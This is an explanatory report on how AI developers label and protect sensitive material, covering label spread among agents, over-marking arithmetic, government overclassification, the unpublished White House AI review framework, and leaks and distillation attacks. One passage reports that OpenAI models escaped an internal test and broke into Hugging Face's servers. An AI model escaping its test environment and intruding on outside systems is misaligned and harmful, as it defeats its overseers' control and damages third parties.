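This rule should apply only to labels assigned for business reasons. If someone posts a prompt that gets weapons advice from a model on an obscure forum, releasing the developer's copy would still be dangerous because it would draw attention to the prompt and confirm that it works.

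### Notes written by AI agents

An AI agent can read hundreds of files in an hour and write notes on them for staff and other agents, and nobody can easily tell which files influenced a given sentence. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) explains that the default is to give new text the combined labels of everything the model read to produce it. This is safe, but if an agent with a lasting memory opens one Highly restricted file in the morning, its notes will be labelled Highly restricted all day, and so will the notes of any agent that reads them. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls the end result "label explosion", where every piece of data carries every label and the labels are useless.

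Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated how sensitive labels spread in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*. They gave teams of agents tasks made up of linked *tool calls*, such as file searches, and marked some calls as sensitive. They then measured the share of all calls that ended up with the sensitive label. In one test, five agents carried out tasks of 20 calls, four of them initially marked sensitive. The share was about 5 percentage points higher when the agents could communicate only through a central coordinator than when each could speak directly to whichever agent needed its results.

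Confining sensitive tools to a few agents reduced the spread. Using more agents also helped, but it can mean many more connections to monitor. Five fully connected agents have 10 links, and twenty have 190. No arrangement stopped the spread, so Gregory and colleagues conclude that developers also need a way to lower labels. They used only two labels and no real language models, so the percentages are a rough guide at best. The conclusion hardly depends on them, though, because any increase in a label is permanent unless there is a way to lower it.

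One way to lower a label is to run the model again. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) describes work by Siddiqui and colleagues, who identify the messages that influenced an answer and have the model rewrite it from those alone. The new answer is about as useful and needs only the labels of those messages. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes replacing fixed labels with estimates of how much each source contributed. These estimates would help a reviewer, but somebody would still have to choose the cut-off at which more people may read the file.

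Agents will also meet unmarked material. *Backchaining Loss of Control Mitigations from Mission-Specific Benchmarks in National Security* (Pistillo, Faraone and Herman, 2026) describes an assistant that holds 11 pages of handwritten notes from a top-secret briefing, some with unmarked lines. An analyst cleared only for Secret material asks for a summary. In the paper's preferred answer, the assistant proposes a marking and a confidence level for each unmarked line, leaves those lines out of the summary, tells the analyst it has done so and refers them to a person. The paper also recommends removing the assistant's permission to write markings into the notes or to summarise unmarked lines. This is safer than relying on instructions, because the assistant then can't release a line it has misjudged.

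The imaginary developer's agents start each task with an empty memory. Their working notes keep the highest label they have received, and software deletes the notes after 30 days. Finished reports get a lower label if the model can rewrite them from less sensitive sources, but a person must approve the change if the agent has read anything Highly restricted.

### Why careful marking still over-marks

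Suppose the developer has 10,000 documents, of which 200 are sensitive. A careful labeller, human or software, catches 95 per cent of the sensitive documents and wrongly labels 5 per cent of the rest. It therefore labels 190 sensitive documents, misses 10, and labels 490 of the other 9,800. Of the 680 documents it labels, 490 (72 per cent) need no label.

The marker hasn't been careless. Harmless documents outnumber sensitive ones by 49 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces more labels than the sensitive documents do. The share of needless labels changes quickly with that rate:

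| Harmless documents wrongly marked | Correct labels | Needless labels | Needless share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 190 | 49 | 21% |
| 1% | 190 | 98 | 34% |
| 2% | 190 | 196 | 51% |
| 5% | 190 | 490 | 72% |
| 10% | 190 | 980 | 84% |

If the marker were more cautious, catching 99 per cent of sensitive documents but wrongly marking 10 per cent of the rest, it would find eight more sensitive documents and add 490 needless labels, or about 61 for each extra catch. That is worthwhile only if missing a sensitive document does more than about 61 times as much harm as a needless label, which may well be true of working jailbreaks but is unlikely for meeting notes.

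A second check works better. If another marker with the original error rates independently reviewed the 680 labelled documents, about 180 correct labels and 25 needless ones would remain, but roughly ten more documents would be missed. The gain would be smaller in practice because reviewers tend to make the same mistakes.

The developer can also concentrate on teams that handle a lot of sensitive material. If 2,000 of 10,000 documents are sensitive, the original marker applies 1,900 correct labels and 400 needless ones, so only 17 per cent of its labels are needless.

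### What automatic markers can do

Published accuracy figures for marking software can be misleading. Zainab, Khalid and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Classical and Transformer-Based Models for Document Sensitivity Classification*, tested six programs on 16,000 American diplomatic cables from a WikiLeaks collection. Some cables repeated their own classification in the text. One simple program was 99.0 per cent accurate with those classifications in place and 86.26 per cent after the team removed them. A developer that trains a marker on its own labelled files could easily make the mistake of leaving the labels in the text.

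The best program, a small language model called BERT, found 86.66 per cent of the sensitive cables, and 92.21 per cent of its "sensitive" labels were right. But more than half the cables in the test were sensitive, and the figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 8 per cent of those that weren't. Among the 10,000 documents above, it would flag about 173 correctly and 790 wrongly, so only 18 per cent of its "sensitive" labels would be right.

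Zainab, Khan and colleagues (2026) describe a more elaborate system in *A Channel-Boosted Multi-Agent System with Iterative Consultation for Document Sensitivity Classification*. Its core version found 92.01 per cent of the sensitive cables, and by the same arithmetic would make 184 correct labels and about 1,050 needless ones. The system was often highly confident when it was wrong, which makes it harder to pick out doubtful cases for a person to check.

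False-alarm rates vary widely between models. *Security Document Classification with a Fine-Tuned Local Large Language Model* (Dobrovolskyi, 2026) reports a rate of 2.0 per cent on harmless documents for a model trained for the task. Four general models from 2025, given only instructions, had rates between 22.4 and 63.2 per cent. At the highest rate, a marker would needlessly label more than 6,000 of the 10,000 documents. Current models may do much better. The test documents were synthetic, and the official labels were unreliable. In a wider check that included real documents, reviewers examined 25 disagreements between the trained model and the official labels and attributed 15 to errors in the labels.

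Redaction requires a developer to mark single sentences, which is harder still. *To Redact, or not to Redact?* (Larooij and Graus, 2026) tested how well language models could find sentences that reveal internal deliberation in Clinton White House records. The best setup on a small local model found 80 per cent of the protected sentences, but only 54 per cent of the sentences it flagged were protected. Such a tool could draw a reviewer's attention to likely passages but couldn't replace the reviewer.

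The most useful evidence from real work comes from the State Department, whose reviewers decide which 25-year-old cables must stay classified. They kept about 2 per cent of the 1998 cables classified, the same rate as in the example. *Automating Declassification and FOIA Requests* (Stehle, Gersch and colleagues, 2024) describes software that clears cables with very low scores, proposes keeping those with very high scores classified and leaves the rest to people. At first it cleared 72,891 of 121,536 cables, proposed keeping 1,427 classified and left 47,218 undecided, according to an article from the American Historical Association (2023). Retraining on reviewers' corrections cut the undecided share from 39 to 8 per cent.

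People still checked every proposal to keep a cable secret. In the second round they agreed with only 58.1 per cent of 405 such proposals. Stehle and colleagues attribute this to a misreading of the guidance, which they say the analysis corrected, so the software may have performed better than the figure suggests.

Reviewers agreed with 99.5 per cent of a sample of the cleared cables. The department accepted the software's decision on about 97,000 cables and kept only about 2,400 secret. If the sample was representative, the software cleared nearly 500 cables that a reviewer would have kept secret, or roughly one in six of all such cables.

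That may be acceptable in return for cutting human review by 80 per cent, the saving given in the US Department of State's *AI Pilot Results* (2024), because most secrets become less sensitive over 25 years. It would be far too risky for new jailbreaks or virology data. An AI developer could reasonably let software propose downgrades for old Internal and Restricted files, while people confirm every label in the top tier and every removal from it.

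### What to measure

| Measure | Warning sign | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Share of documents in each tier | The top tier grows although the developer holds no more dangerous material | Copies and long email threads inflate the count |
| Successful challenges | Many succeed, so first labels are too strict | A low number may mean that staff don't bother |
| Time from trigger to downgrade | The typical wait exceeds a month | The figure leaves out labels that nobody has lowered yet |
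| Access requests refused | Appeals reverse a large share of refusals | People stop asking |

The developer should decide how to count labelled documents before it starts. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute, the American government's counts of classification decisions stop at 2017 because agencies' data were poor and inconsistent. A developer with tagged files can count automatically, but it still has to decide, for example, whether a thread of thirty emails is one labelled document or thirty.

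Each measure should be read alongside another. If owners refuse 40 of 200 access requests and appeals reverse 30 of those refusals, the reader lists are too narrow, but if nobody appeals, a company can learn very little from the same 40 refusals. The Knight First Amendment Institute suggests paying awards to government staff who successfully challenge a classification in good faith, and a company could do the same cheaply.

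None of the four measures finds sensitive documents that nobody labelled, and random checks won't find many either. In the example, 10 sensitive documents sit among 9,320 unlabelled ones, so an auditor who reads 100 at random has only about a 10 per cent chance of finding one, and would have to read about 2,400 to have a 95 per cent chance. The auditor can find them with less work by searching where they are likely to be, such as the chat channels of teams that work on restricted methods. The developer can also plant realistic dummy documents and count how many the markers catch.

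## Overclassification

When few documents are sensitive, most of those labeled sensitive can be harmless, even if the person labeling them is careful and impartial. The people who choose labels are seldom impartial, because they would take the blame for a leak, while a needless label burdens someone else.

### Why people choose the higher label

A labeller who applied the cut-off *C*/(*C* + *L*) would weigh the loss from restricting something harmless (*C*) against the harm from disclosure (*L*). But an official who marks a routine memo Secret bears almost none of that loss herself, so her personal *C* is close to zero and she will restrict the memo even if the risk is tiny.

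The prosecution of Thomas Drake, a former NSA official, shows how much more harshly the government can treat mishandling secrets than overclassifying them. In 2010 prosecutors charged him under the Espionage Act with illegally keeping secret documents, and he faced up to 35 years in prison. One of the documents was a short internal message congratulating staff on a project. J. William Leonard, a former head of ISOO, the office that supervises classification, examined the message for the defence and concluded that it should not have been classified. Prosecutors dropped the main charges in 2011, and Drake pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour. Leonard then asked the government to discipline the officials responsible for classifying the message, but ISOO rejected his complaint.

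AI companies punish leaks too. OpenAI dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024 over an alleged leak. He said he had shown three outside researchers a brainstorming document about safety after removing the sensitive part. The dismissal gave his colleagues a new reason to share less, regardless of who was right about the document.

Copying an old label is easier than deciding on a new one. An engineer who summarises a Restricted report can copy its label onto the summary in a second, and nobody will criticise her. To lower the label, she has to work out which sentence made the report sensitive and perhaps find the report's owner, and she takes the blame if she is wrong. If this review takes fifteen minutes and staff write 40 such summaries a day, reviewing them all takes ten hours of staff time a day.

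Secrecy can also hide mistakes. After a B-29 bomber crashed in Georgia in 1948, the widows of three civilian engineers sued the government. The Air Force refused to produce the accident report, citing secret equipment on board, and in 1953 the Supreme Court accepted that reason without reading the report. When one engineer's daughter found the declassified report in 2000, it described poor maintenance and gave little detail about the equipment. A motive to hide fault is hard to prove even after the document is released. An appeals court refused to reopen the case in 2005, reasoning that even ordinary facts about the aircraft might once have helped an adversary.

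Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan, who led a national inquiry into secrecy, described secrets as assets that agencies hoard and trade with one another. Companies have a more obvious reason for secrecy because they compete commercially. A developer can call a training method dangerous when its main importance is commercial, and its staff may sincerely believe that the method is dangerous.

### What two commissions found

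In its unanimous 1997 report, Moynihan's Commission on Protecting and Reducing Government Secrecy treated secrecy as a form of regulation in which officials control what citizens may know, but citizens can't see the rules or weigh their drawbacks. It also argued that excessive secrecy weakens the protection of real secrets, because people who see trivial papers marked Secret stop respecting the marking. This seems plausible but is hard to test.

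The commission proposed a law, which Congress never passed, requiring officials to weigh the public benefit of disclosure before classifying anything. Most classifications would have lapsed after ten years unless an agency renewed them, and very few would have lasted beyond thirty.

The 9/11 Commission found in 2004 that officials risked punishment for sharing information and got little reward for it, while nobody had to bear the long-term consequences of overclassifying. In its best-known example, the CIA knew by March 2000 that Khalid al-Mihdhar had an American visa and that Nawaf al-Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles, but the government didn't put the two future hijackers on a watchlist until August 2001. At a meeting in June 2001, an FBI analyst showed criminal investigators photographs of al-Mihdhar but held back intelligence reports about him because she believed their markings barred her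 from sharing them.

In August 2001, the FBI arrested Zacarias Moussaoui, an al-Qaeda member training at a flight school. The commission also thought that publicity about his arrest and a possible hijacking threat might have derailed the plot.

These findings are stronger evidence of problems with sharing than of overclassification. Much of the intelligence on the hijackers deserved protection, and officials had misunderstood the legal rules on passing intelligence to criminal investigators. Correctly classifying information can do as much damage as overclassifying it if the list of permitted readers leaves out the person who could act on it.

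### How much secrecy is needless?

Officials and former officials have offered estimates for more than fifty years:

| Source | Judgement | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Science Board task force, 1970 | The government could cut classified scientific and technical information by perhaps 90% | Expert opinion |
| William Florence, retired Air Force classification specialist, 1971 | Releasing at least 99.5% of classified documents would not harm defence | Experience |
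| Defense Department inspector general, 1995 | Needless classification does not explain the size of the department's holdings | Internal review |
| Carol Haave, Defense Department security official, 2004 | Perhaps half of classified material is overclassified | Opinion given to Congress |
| Thomas Kean, chair of the 9/11 Commission, 2004 | Three-quarters of the classified material he read needed no classification | What he happened to read |
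| ISOO audit, 2006 | 24% of sampled records were clearly unsuitable for classification, and another 12% were doubtful | Review of 1,353 records |

These figures don't all measure the same thing. Some cover material that should never have been secret, while others also include material that was classified too high or for too long. Kean read mostly about terrorism, while Florence had worked with military paperwork. Most of the estimates came from people arguing for reform, none of whom published a sample that others could check.

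The ISOO audit is the best evidence because reviewers looked at individual records. But they sampled records that agencies had withdrawn from the open shelves of the National Archives, a group in which one would expect mistakes. The 24 per cent figure is therefore weak evidence of how often officers misclassify new intelligence reports.

The State Department keeps only about 2 per cent of 25-year-old cables classified, but some of the other 98 per cent may have been sensitive when diplomats wrote them.

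ISOO's statistics measure the amount of classification, not how much of it is wrong. The number of derivative decisions rose from 23 million in 2008 to 55 million in 2009, largely because ISOO had told agencies to count electronic documents differently. It peaked at 95 million in 2012 and fell to 49 million in 2017.

Agencies estimated that they spent $18.4 billion protecting classified information in 2017, about 0.5% of it on declassification. The total covers guards, secure computers and background checks, so removing half the labels would not save half the money. It also excludes the losses to everyone who needed the information and didn't get it, which may be larger.

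### What the 2010 Act changed

The Reducing Over-Classification Act followed from the 9/11 Commission's work. It required regular training for people who do derivative marking, allowed agencies to consider accurate classification when giving cash awards, and required inspectors general to examine their agencies' practices once by 2013 and again by 2016. It also created a post at the Department of Homeland Security to help get information to state and local officials.

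In 2013 the Justice Department's inspector general found several documents that had been classified without justification and a persistent misunderstanding of the rules, but no sign of widespread misclassification. That verdict is much milder than Kean's or Florence's. Inspectors who check documents against an agency's own guide tend to find marking errors, but they will miss a guide that makes too much secret.

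Original classification decisions fell from about 225,000 in 2010 to 58,501 in 2017. The Act probably doesn't account for the whole fall, because President Obama's 2009 order had taken effect only months before it and made agencies review their classification guides. Derivative decisions kept rising for two years after the Act passed. Congress added no new penalty for overclassification and gave outsiders no way to challenge a label in court, so officials deciding whether to classify a document had much the same incentives as before.

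### Secrets that other people can work out

The 1979 *Progressive* case tested whether a government can keep a fact secret when an outsider can derive it. Howard Morland, who was not a physicist, had written an article on the hydrogen bomb for the magazine after several months of research that included visits to nuclear sites. When the magazine asked the Energy Department to check the draft, officials replied that parts of it were Restricted Data and offered to rewrite them. The editors refused, and the government sued.

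Judge Robert Warren stopped publication in March. He reasoned that wrongly stopping the article would infringe the magazine's freedom of speech, but wrongly allowing it "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all".

In May a researcher found a detailed government report on hydrogen bombs on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library, where officials had placed it after declassifying it by mistake. Then Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who studied nuclear weapons as a hobby, wrote his own account of the design in a letter to a senator. A newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed the letter on 16 September, and the government dropped its case the next day. *The Progressive* published Morland's article in its November issue.

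The lawsuit had also made the secret easier to identify, because anyone following the case could infer that Morland's draft, until then one amateur's theory, was roughly right. Still, the central design idea dated from 1951 and had stayed out of print for 28 years, so secrecy had worked while few people were looking. Morland's article also didn't give full instructions for building a bomb, and a state that wanted one would still have needed the materials and the engineers.

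AI training methods are less likely to stay secret that long, because several well-funded companies are looking for the same improvements. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, and kept most of the method private. In January 2025, DeepSeek published a method for building a comparable model. Mark Chen, a senior OpenAI researcher, acknowledged that DeepSeek had independently found some of the same core ideas. OpenAI's product had also shown DeepSeek that such a method existed, an advantage that sensitivity labels couldn't remove.

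Suppose five rivals each have an independent 10 per cent chance per month of finding a method. After six months, each has a 47 per cent chance of having found it, and the chance that at least one has is 96 per cent. A government trying to keep the method from everyone has almost certainly failed by then, but a developer protecting its lead still has an advantage over about half its competitors. If a rival that has found the method publishes it, the developer loses its lead over the others as well.

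Information can easily stay classified long after it has become public. Mathematicians at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, worked out the main ideas of public-key cryptography between 1970 and 1974. Academics in the United States published the same ideas in 1976 and 1977, and those ideas became a foundation of internet security. GCHQ didn't acknowledge its own work until December 1997, a few weeks after the death of James Ellis, who had begun it. Adversaries might have learned something about the agency's abilities from an earlier acknowledgement, but that risk hardly seems to justify twenty years of secrecy.

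### The White House's unpublished framework

On 3 August 2026 a White House official said Executive Order 14409's voluntary framework for reviewing AI models was complete. The order's cyber benchmarks are classified, and officials will share the threshold for a covered model with developers and researchers only "as appropriate". But Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) noted that the order doesn't designate the framework itself as classified. The official said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

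| Part | Status | Who has seen it |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber benchmarks | Classified | Officials and anyone they clear |
| Threshold for a covered model | Classified | Developers and researchers, where officials think it appropriate |
| Text of the framework | Apparently unclassified in August, withheld in October partly on national security grounds | Companies the White House invited |
| Names of trusted partners | Withheld | AI labs, by email |

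Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft. On 4 August officials presented the finished version to a larger group that included Meta and Nvidia, and the companies agreed to the arrangement, according to Fortune (2026). Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in September that the companies could not scan or photograph the document and had to rely largely on memory.

Reporters had the outline within a day. Axios' account of the meeting, also titled *Scoop* (2026), describes a covered model as a closed one with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either term. During the government's review of up to 30 days, developers would limit their own employees' access, keep the model in a high-security environment and log everyone who used it. A sensitivity tier sets handling requirements like these, and the engineers who must follow them would need the exact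 wording.

According to Mitchell (2026) in *SCOOP*, defenders of the secrecy cited national security and the fact that the document was still changing. The latter is a weak reason, because a government can publish a dated version and replace it later. National security is a good reason to keep some parts of the process secret. Detailed tests of hacking ability could help attackers measure and improve their own systems, as Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out. A list of trusted partners might also show spies where to look for an unreleased model.

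Neither risk requires officials to hide the procedure. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, told Mitchell that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but none to hide how the programme works. He seems right, since officials could publish the definitions, the steps and the developer's duties, and keep the test questions and partners' names in an annex.

Companies that missed the meeting may be at a disadvantage. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) describes a letter from more than 25 organisations on the left and right, which argued that secrecy entrenches the biggest labs. The framework excludes open models and less advanced systems, so it probably doesn't cover many smaller companies, but they can't check. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports concern in the industry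 that firms without a briefing would not volunteer for a review they knew so little about. In that case, secrecy would leave the government with fewer models to test.

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government, requested the records from four federal bodies under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. Its *Complaint* (2026) says the group wants only the framework's text, the terms, the participants and the way officials decide who gets access, not the classified benchmarks or thresholds.

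The first release came quickly, but *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reported that nearly everything in its 132 pages was blanked out, apart from the names of two White House technology officials. Protect Democracy then narrowed its request and reached an agreement with the government. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the government refused on 30 October to produce the key documents despite that agreement.

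Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the refusal. The government had found 30 records, 60 pages in all, and withheld every page:

- **The framework** is a seven-page document dated 31 July. The government cited national security, a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, and the confidentiality of internal advice.
- **A draft executive order** from May, also seven pages, is the only record the government identified on its legal authority. It cited the confidentiality of internal and legal advice.
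- **Messages to AI labs**, 28 records totalling 46 pages, name the trusted partners cleared for early access. The government said that the names came from confidential customer lists.

The national security exemption applies only to properly classified information, and that requirement is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August. If the framework was already classified at the 4 August meeting, everyone who read it there needed a clearance. If officials classified it after the request arrived, the 2009 order on classification required them to do so document by document and under a senior official's direction. It is unclear which happened. The government's letter also warned of "grave damage to national security", a phrase that falls between the order's standards for Secret and Top Secret.

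The government also said that it could not separate out any part for release. That is hard to believe of the framework, because the published executive order already lists the subjects the framework must cover, and a page repeating them would reveal nothing.

The framework remains unpublished, and Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the government's grounds as of early November. Nothing public shows that officials are hiding an embarrassment or favouring particular companies, but outsiders can't rule out either without the text. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists among the unknowns whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments, which would matter to a British agency that tests American models before release.

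### When a leak can't be undone

Judge Warren chose the error that a later court could correct. Anyone who leans towards secrecy also prefers the error that can be corrected later, and this is clearly right for model weights or a method for making a virus more contagious.

An owner can lift a needless label later, but defenders can't recover the time they lost. The NSA reportedly exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows for more than five years without telling the company. It warned Microsoft only after losing control of the attack code, and Microsoft released a fix in March 2017. The Shadow Brokers published the code in April. In May the WannaCry attack, which used the code, disrupted British hospitals and computers in about 150 countries. An earlier warning would have given everyone years to install the fix. But the leak also made the attack possible, and many victims had not installed a fix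 that was two months old, so the case doesn't entirely support either disclosure or secrecy.

Protect Democracy makes a similar argument about AI. In July 2026 OpenAI models escaped from an internal test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI and outside evaluators published detailed accounts within about six weeks. Other developers and evaluators could start work on the problem, but they couldn't tell whether the government's review tests for that problem or whether their fixes would conflict with its requirements.

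Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer discovers a flaw in its test environment that ten other companies also have, which gives each of them a 2 per cent chance of a serious incident per month. If the developer stays silent for six months, the ten can expect about 1.1 incidents between them. If it tells them and each takes a month to fix the flaw, they can expect 0.2. Each company also has a 1 per cent chance of leaking the details, so the chance of at least one leak is just under 10 per cent. Telling them is still better unless a leak would do about ten times as much harm as an incident.

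If the developer published the details instead, disclosure would be certain, so publication would be worthwhile only if it did less harm than about one incident. A working method for spreading a virus would fail both tests. A description of a badly isolated test machine would probably pass the first, and might pass the second if outsiders couldn't reach the machine. The White House's cyber benchmarks might fail the second test, because attackers could train their own models against them. Instructions for submitting a model to the government would almost certainly pass.

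## Underprotection

A stricter label would prevent only some leaks. An artifact may leak because someone put it in too low a tier, failed to enforce the right tier, or never labeled it. An employee authorized to read it may also take a copy. Companies often don't disclose leaks, so the known cases may not be typical.

### A forum with too many readers

In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and copied details of how its researchers design models. *The New York Times*, which broke the story in July 2024, reported that the details came from a forum where employees discussed their latest work. The hacker apparently never reached the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives told the board and, at a meeting in April 2023, the staff, but did not tell the public or the FBI. They reasoned that the hacker had taken nothing about customers and was probably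 a private individual. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) also says the hacker had no known ties to a foreign government.

Under the four-tier scheme, the forum was Internal, but some of the posts were probably Restricted. Moving those discussions into compartments would have limited what one intruder could read, but it would also have hidden useful ideas from some researchers. Outsiders can't judge whether that would have been worthwhile without knowing what the hacker took. OpenAI's silence is easier to criticise, because other developers had similar forums and could have tightened them about fifteen months sooner if OpenAI had told them.

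### A limit that recipients could ignore

On 24 February 2023 Meta offered the weights of LLaMA, a family of language models, to researchers who applied for them and accepted a non-commercial licence. About a week later somebody posted a link to the weights on the message board 4chan. Meta acknowledged that some people had tried to get round its approval process, but it defended its release strategy and asked websites to remove copies. In June two US senators wrote to Mark Zuckerberg to ask how Meta had assessed the risks.

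Meta had chosen a restricted tier and a list of permitted readers, but it had no way to enforce either once a researcher had downloaded the file. Vetting can't make up for that when the list is long. If 1,000 people receive a file and each has a 1 in 200 chance of passing it on, the chance that at least one does is over 99 per cent.

Meta could have kept the weights on its own servers and let researchers query the model, but then they could not have studied the weights directly. It could also have put a different hidden mark in each copy. That would have helped identify whoever leaked the file, and might have deterred them, but it would not have undone the leak.

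### Files and keys without a label

In March 2026 *Fortune* reported that nearly 3,000 unpublished files from Anthropic's website system were in a data store that anyone could search. They included a draft announcement of Claude Mythos, a model the company had not yet made public. The system made new files public by default. Anthropic learned of the problem from the magazine, closed the store and blamed human error. The files contained no weights, so the harm was probably small.

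Developers also forget to label access keys. In July 2025 a member of the US government's Department of Government Efficiency accidentally published a key to at least 52 of xAI's internal models, according to AI Frontiers. The key let people use the models but not copy the weights. The journalist Brian Krebs reported that the staff member took the code down after a security company's warning, but that the key still worked afterwards. xAI also needed to cancel the key.

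Even a developer that carefully lists its weights, code and test sets can easily leave out draft announcements and keys. A default would help more than a longer list. Anything without a label would count as Internal, and software would block its publication until a named person approved it. The developer also needs to know what to do when something leaks. The Foundation for American Innovation found that security standards lack a common vocabulary for incidents such as weight theft, and it recommends a written response plan for each type of incident. Without a plan, an engineer who finds a checkpoint on the wrong server may delete it and tell nobody.

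### An insider with permission

Google hired the software engineer Linwei Ding in 2019 to work on the software that runs AI models in its data centres. His job gave him access to the secrets he later took, which Google restricted to employees whose work related to them. According to the US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024), Ding began uploading confidential files to a personal cloud account on 21 May 2022 and had uploaded more than 500 by the following May. New charges from the Department of Justice in February 2025 put the number above 1,000.

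Google noticed an upload in December 2023. Ding told an investigator that he wanted a record of his own work, and on 8 December he signed a statement saying that he had deleted everything. Three weeks later Google learned that he had pitched a start-up to investors in Beijing as its chief executive. Its staff searched his older activity only after that, and found the first uploads, which were then 19 months old. They also found that a colleague had scanned Ding's badge at the office door while Ding was in China. The FBI carried out its first search on 6 January 2024, the day before he was due to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket.

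A jury convicted Ding of economic espionage and trade secret theft in January 2026. The trial evidence was more than two thousand pages about Google's chips and the software that joins thousands of them into one supercomputer (US Department of Justice, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*). In August the judge threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors had not shown that Ding meant to benefit the Chinese government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). He upheld the theft counts, though he called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Law360, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*). Ding's sentence was one day less than a year in prison and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). Ding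 is appealing.

A higher tier would have kept Ding out only by also excluding people who needed the files. Labels on the files would not have stopped him, because he pasted the text into new documents before uploading them. Google logged transfers, but 500 files in 49 weeks is about ten a week, so an alarm set at 50 files a day might never have gone off. At a steady pace, an alarm set at 100 files in any 90 days would have gone off after about ten weeks, but it would have had to detect the copied text, not just the original files. The easiest improvement would have been to search his whole upload history on 8 December instead of accepting his word.

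Labels could still help a company after a theft. Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026) reported that Ding's lawyers argued the documents he copied were not legally trade secrets. American law protects a trade secret only if its owner took reasonable measures to keep it secret. A label that states who may read a document and why it is restricted is good evidence of such measures, provided the company doesn't put the same label on documents that aren't sensitive.

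### Copying a model through its answers

A competitor can also copy much of what a model does without taking any file, by training another model on its outputs, which is called distillation. In March 2023 Stanford researchers paid less than $500 for 52,000 examples written by an OpenAI model and used them to teach the smallest LLaMA model to follow instructions. Developers routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions, but they object when competitors distil those models secretly and on a large scale.

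Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies in February of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) gives the much larger numbers that Anthropic reported in September. The two sets of figures cover different periods, so the daily averages are easier to compare.

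| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

On 8 September three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), published an advisory that named six companies and called distillation the core of their strategy. China's commerce ministry called the American claims "groundless and legally unsound". The advisory supports Anthropic's account, but some of its dates can't be right. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, although OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until August 2025. Neither the advisory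 nor Anthropic's figures show how much of any Chinese model's ability came from distillation rather than the company's own research.

Labels on files don't prevent this loss, because the developer sells the answers. A cap on what each customer can collect doesn't help much either, because the distillers spread their requests across many accounts. In a letter to two senators in June, Anthropic said that people linked to Alibaba had used almost 25,000 accounts for 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June (eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*). That averages about 26 exchanges per account per day, no more than a busy programmer might need. The developer has to look for patterns across accounts, such as shared payment methods or thousands of variations on one prompt.

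It can also give different parts of an answer different protection. The reasoning that a model writes before it answers is especially useful for training a copy. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026) describes a test in which Anthropic trained one copy on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 and another on summaries of it. The first scored 80.4 per cent on SWE-bench Verified and the second 71.8 per cent. OpenAI stopped using this benchmark because models had seen it in training, so memorised answers may have inflated both scores. Even so, the gap is a good reason to treat full reasoning as Restricted while selling the answers, though the summaries evidently still taught the second copy a lot.

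In October Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new defences had cut the data distillers obtained by 90 to 99 per cent. A cut of 99 per cent would leave them with a tenth as much data as a cut of 90 per cent. The American agencies also recommend subtly changing the answers that suspected distillers receive. This would spoil the copied data, but a customer wrongly flagged as a distiller would also get worse answers and might never find out.

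Anthropic argues that the public has a stake in this too, because copied models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. That seems right, since a distiller chooses which answers to train on and has little reason to include refusals. The law offers limited help. As of June 2026, American export controls did not cover large-scale unauthorised distillation (Osmonbekov, 2026).

### Why companies protect too little

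A developer that chooses its own level of protection will usually count only its own losses. Suppose a security measure costs $30 million a year and cuts the annual chance of a weight theft from 10 to 4 per cent. A theft would cost the developer $400 million and would cost everyone else $2 billion through cyberattacks and other misuse. The measure saves the developer an average of $24 million a year, so a developer counting only its own losses should not buy it, even though it saves an average of $144 million a year when everyone's losses are included.

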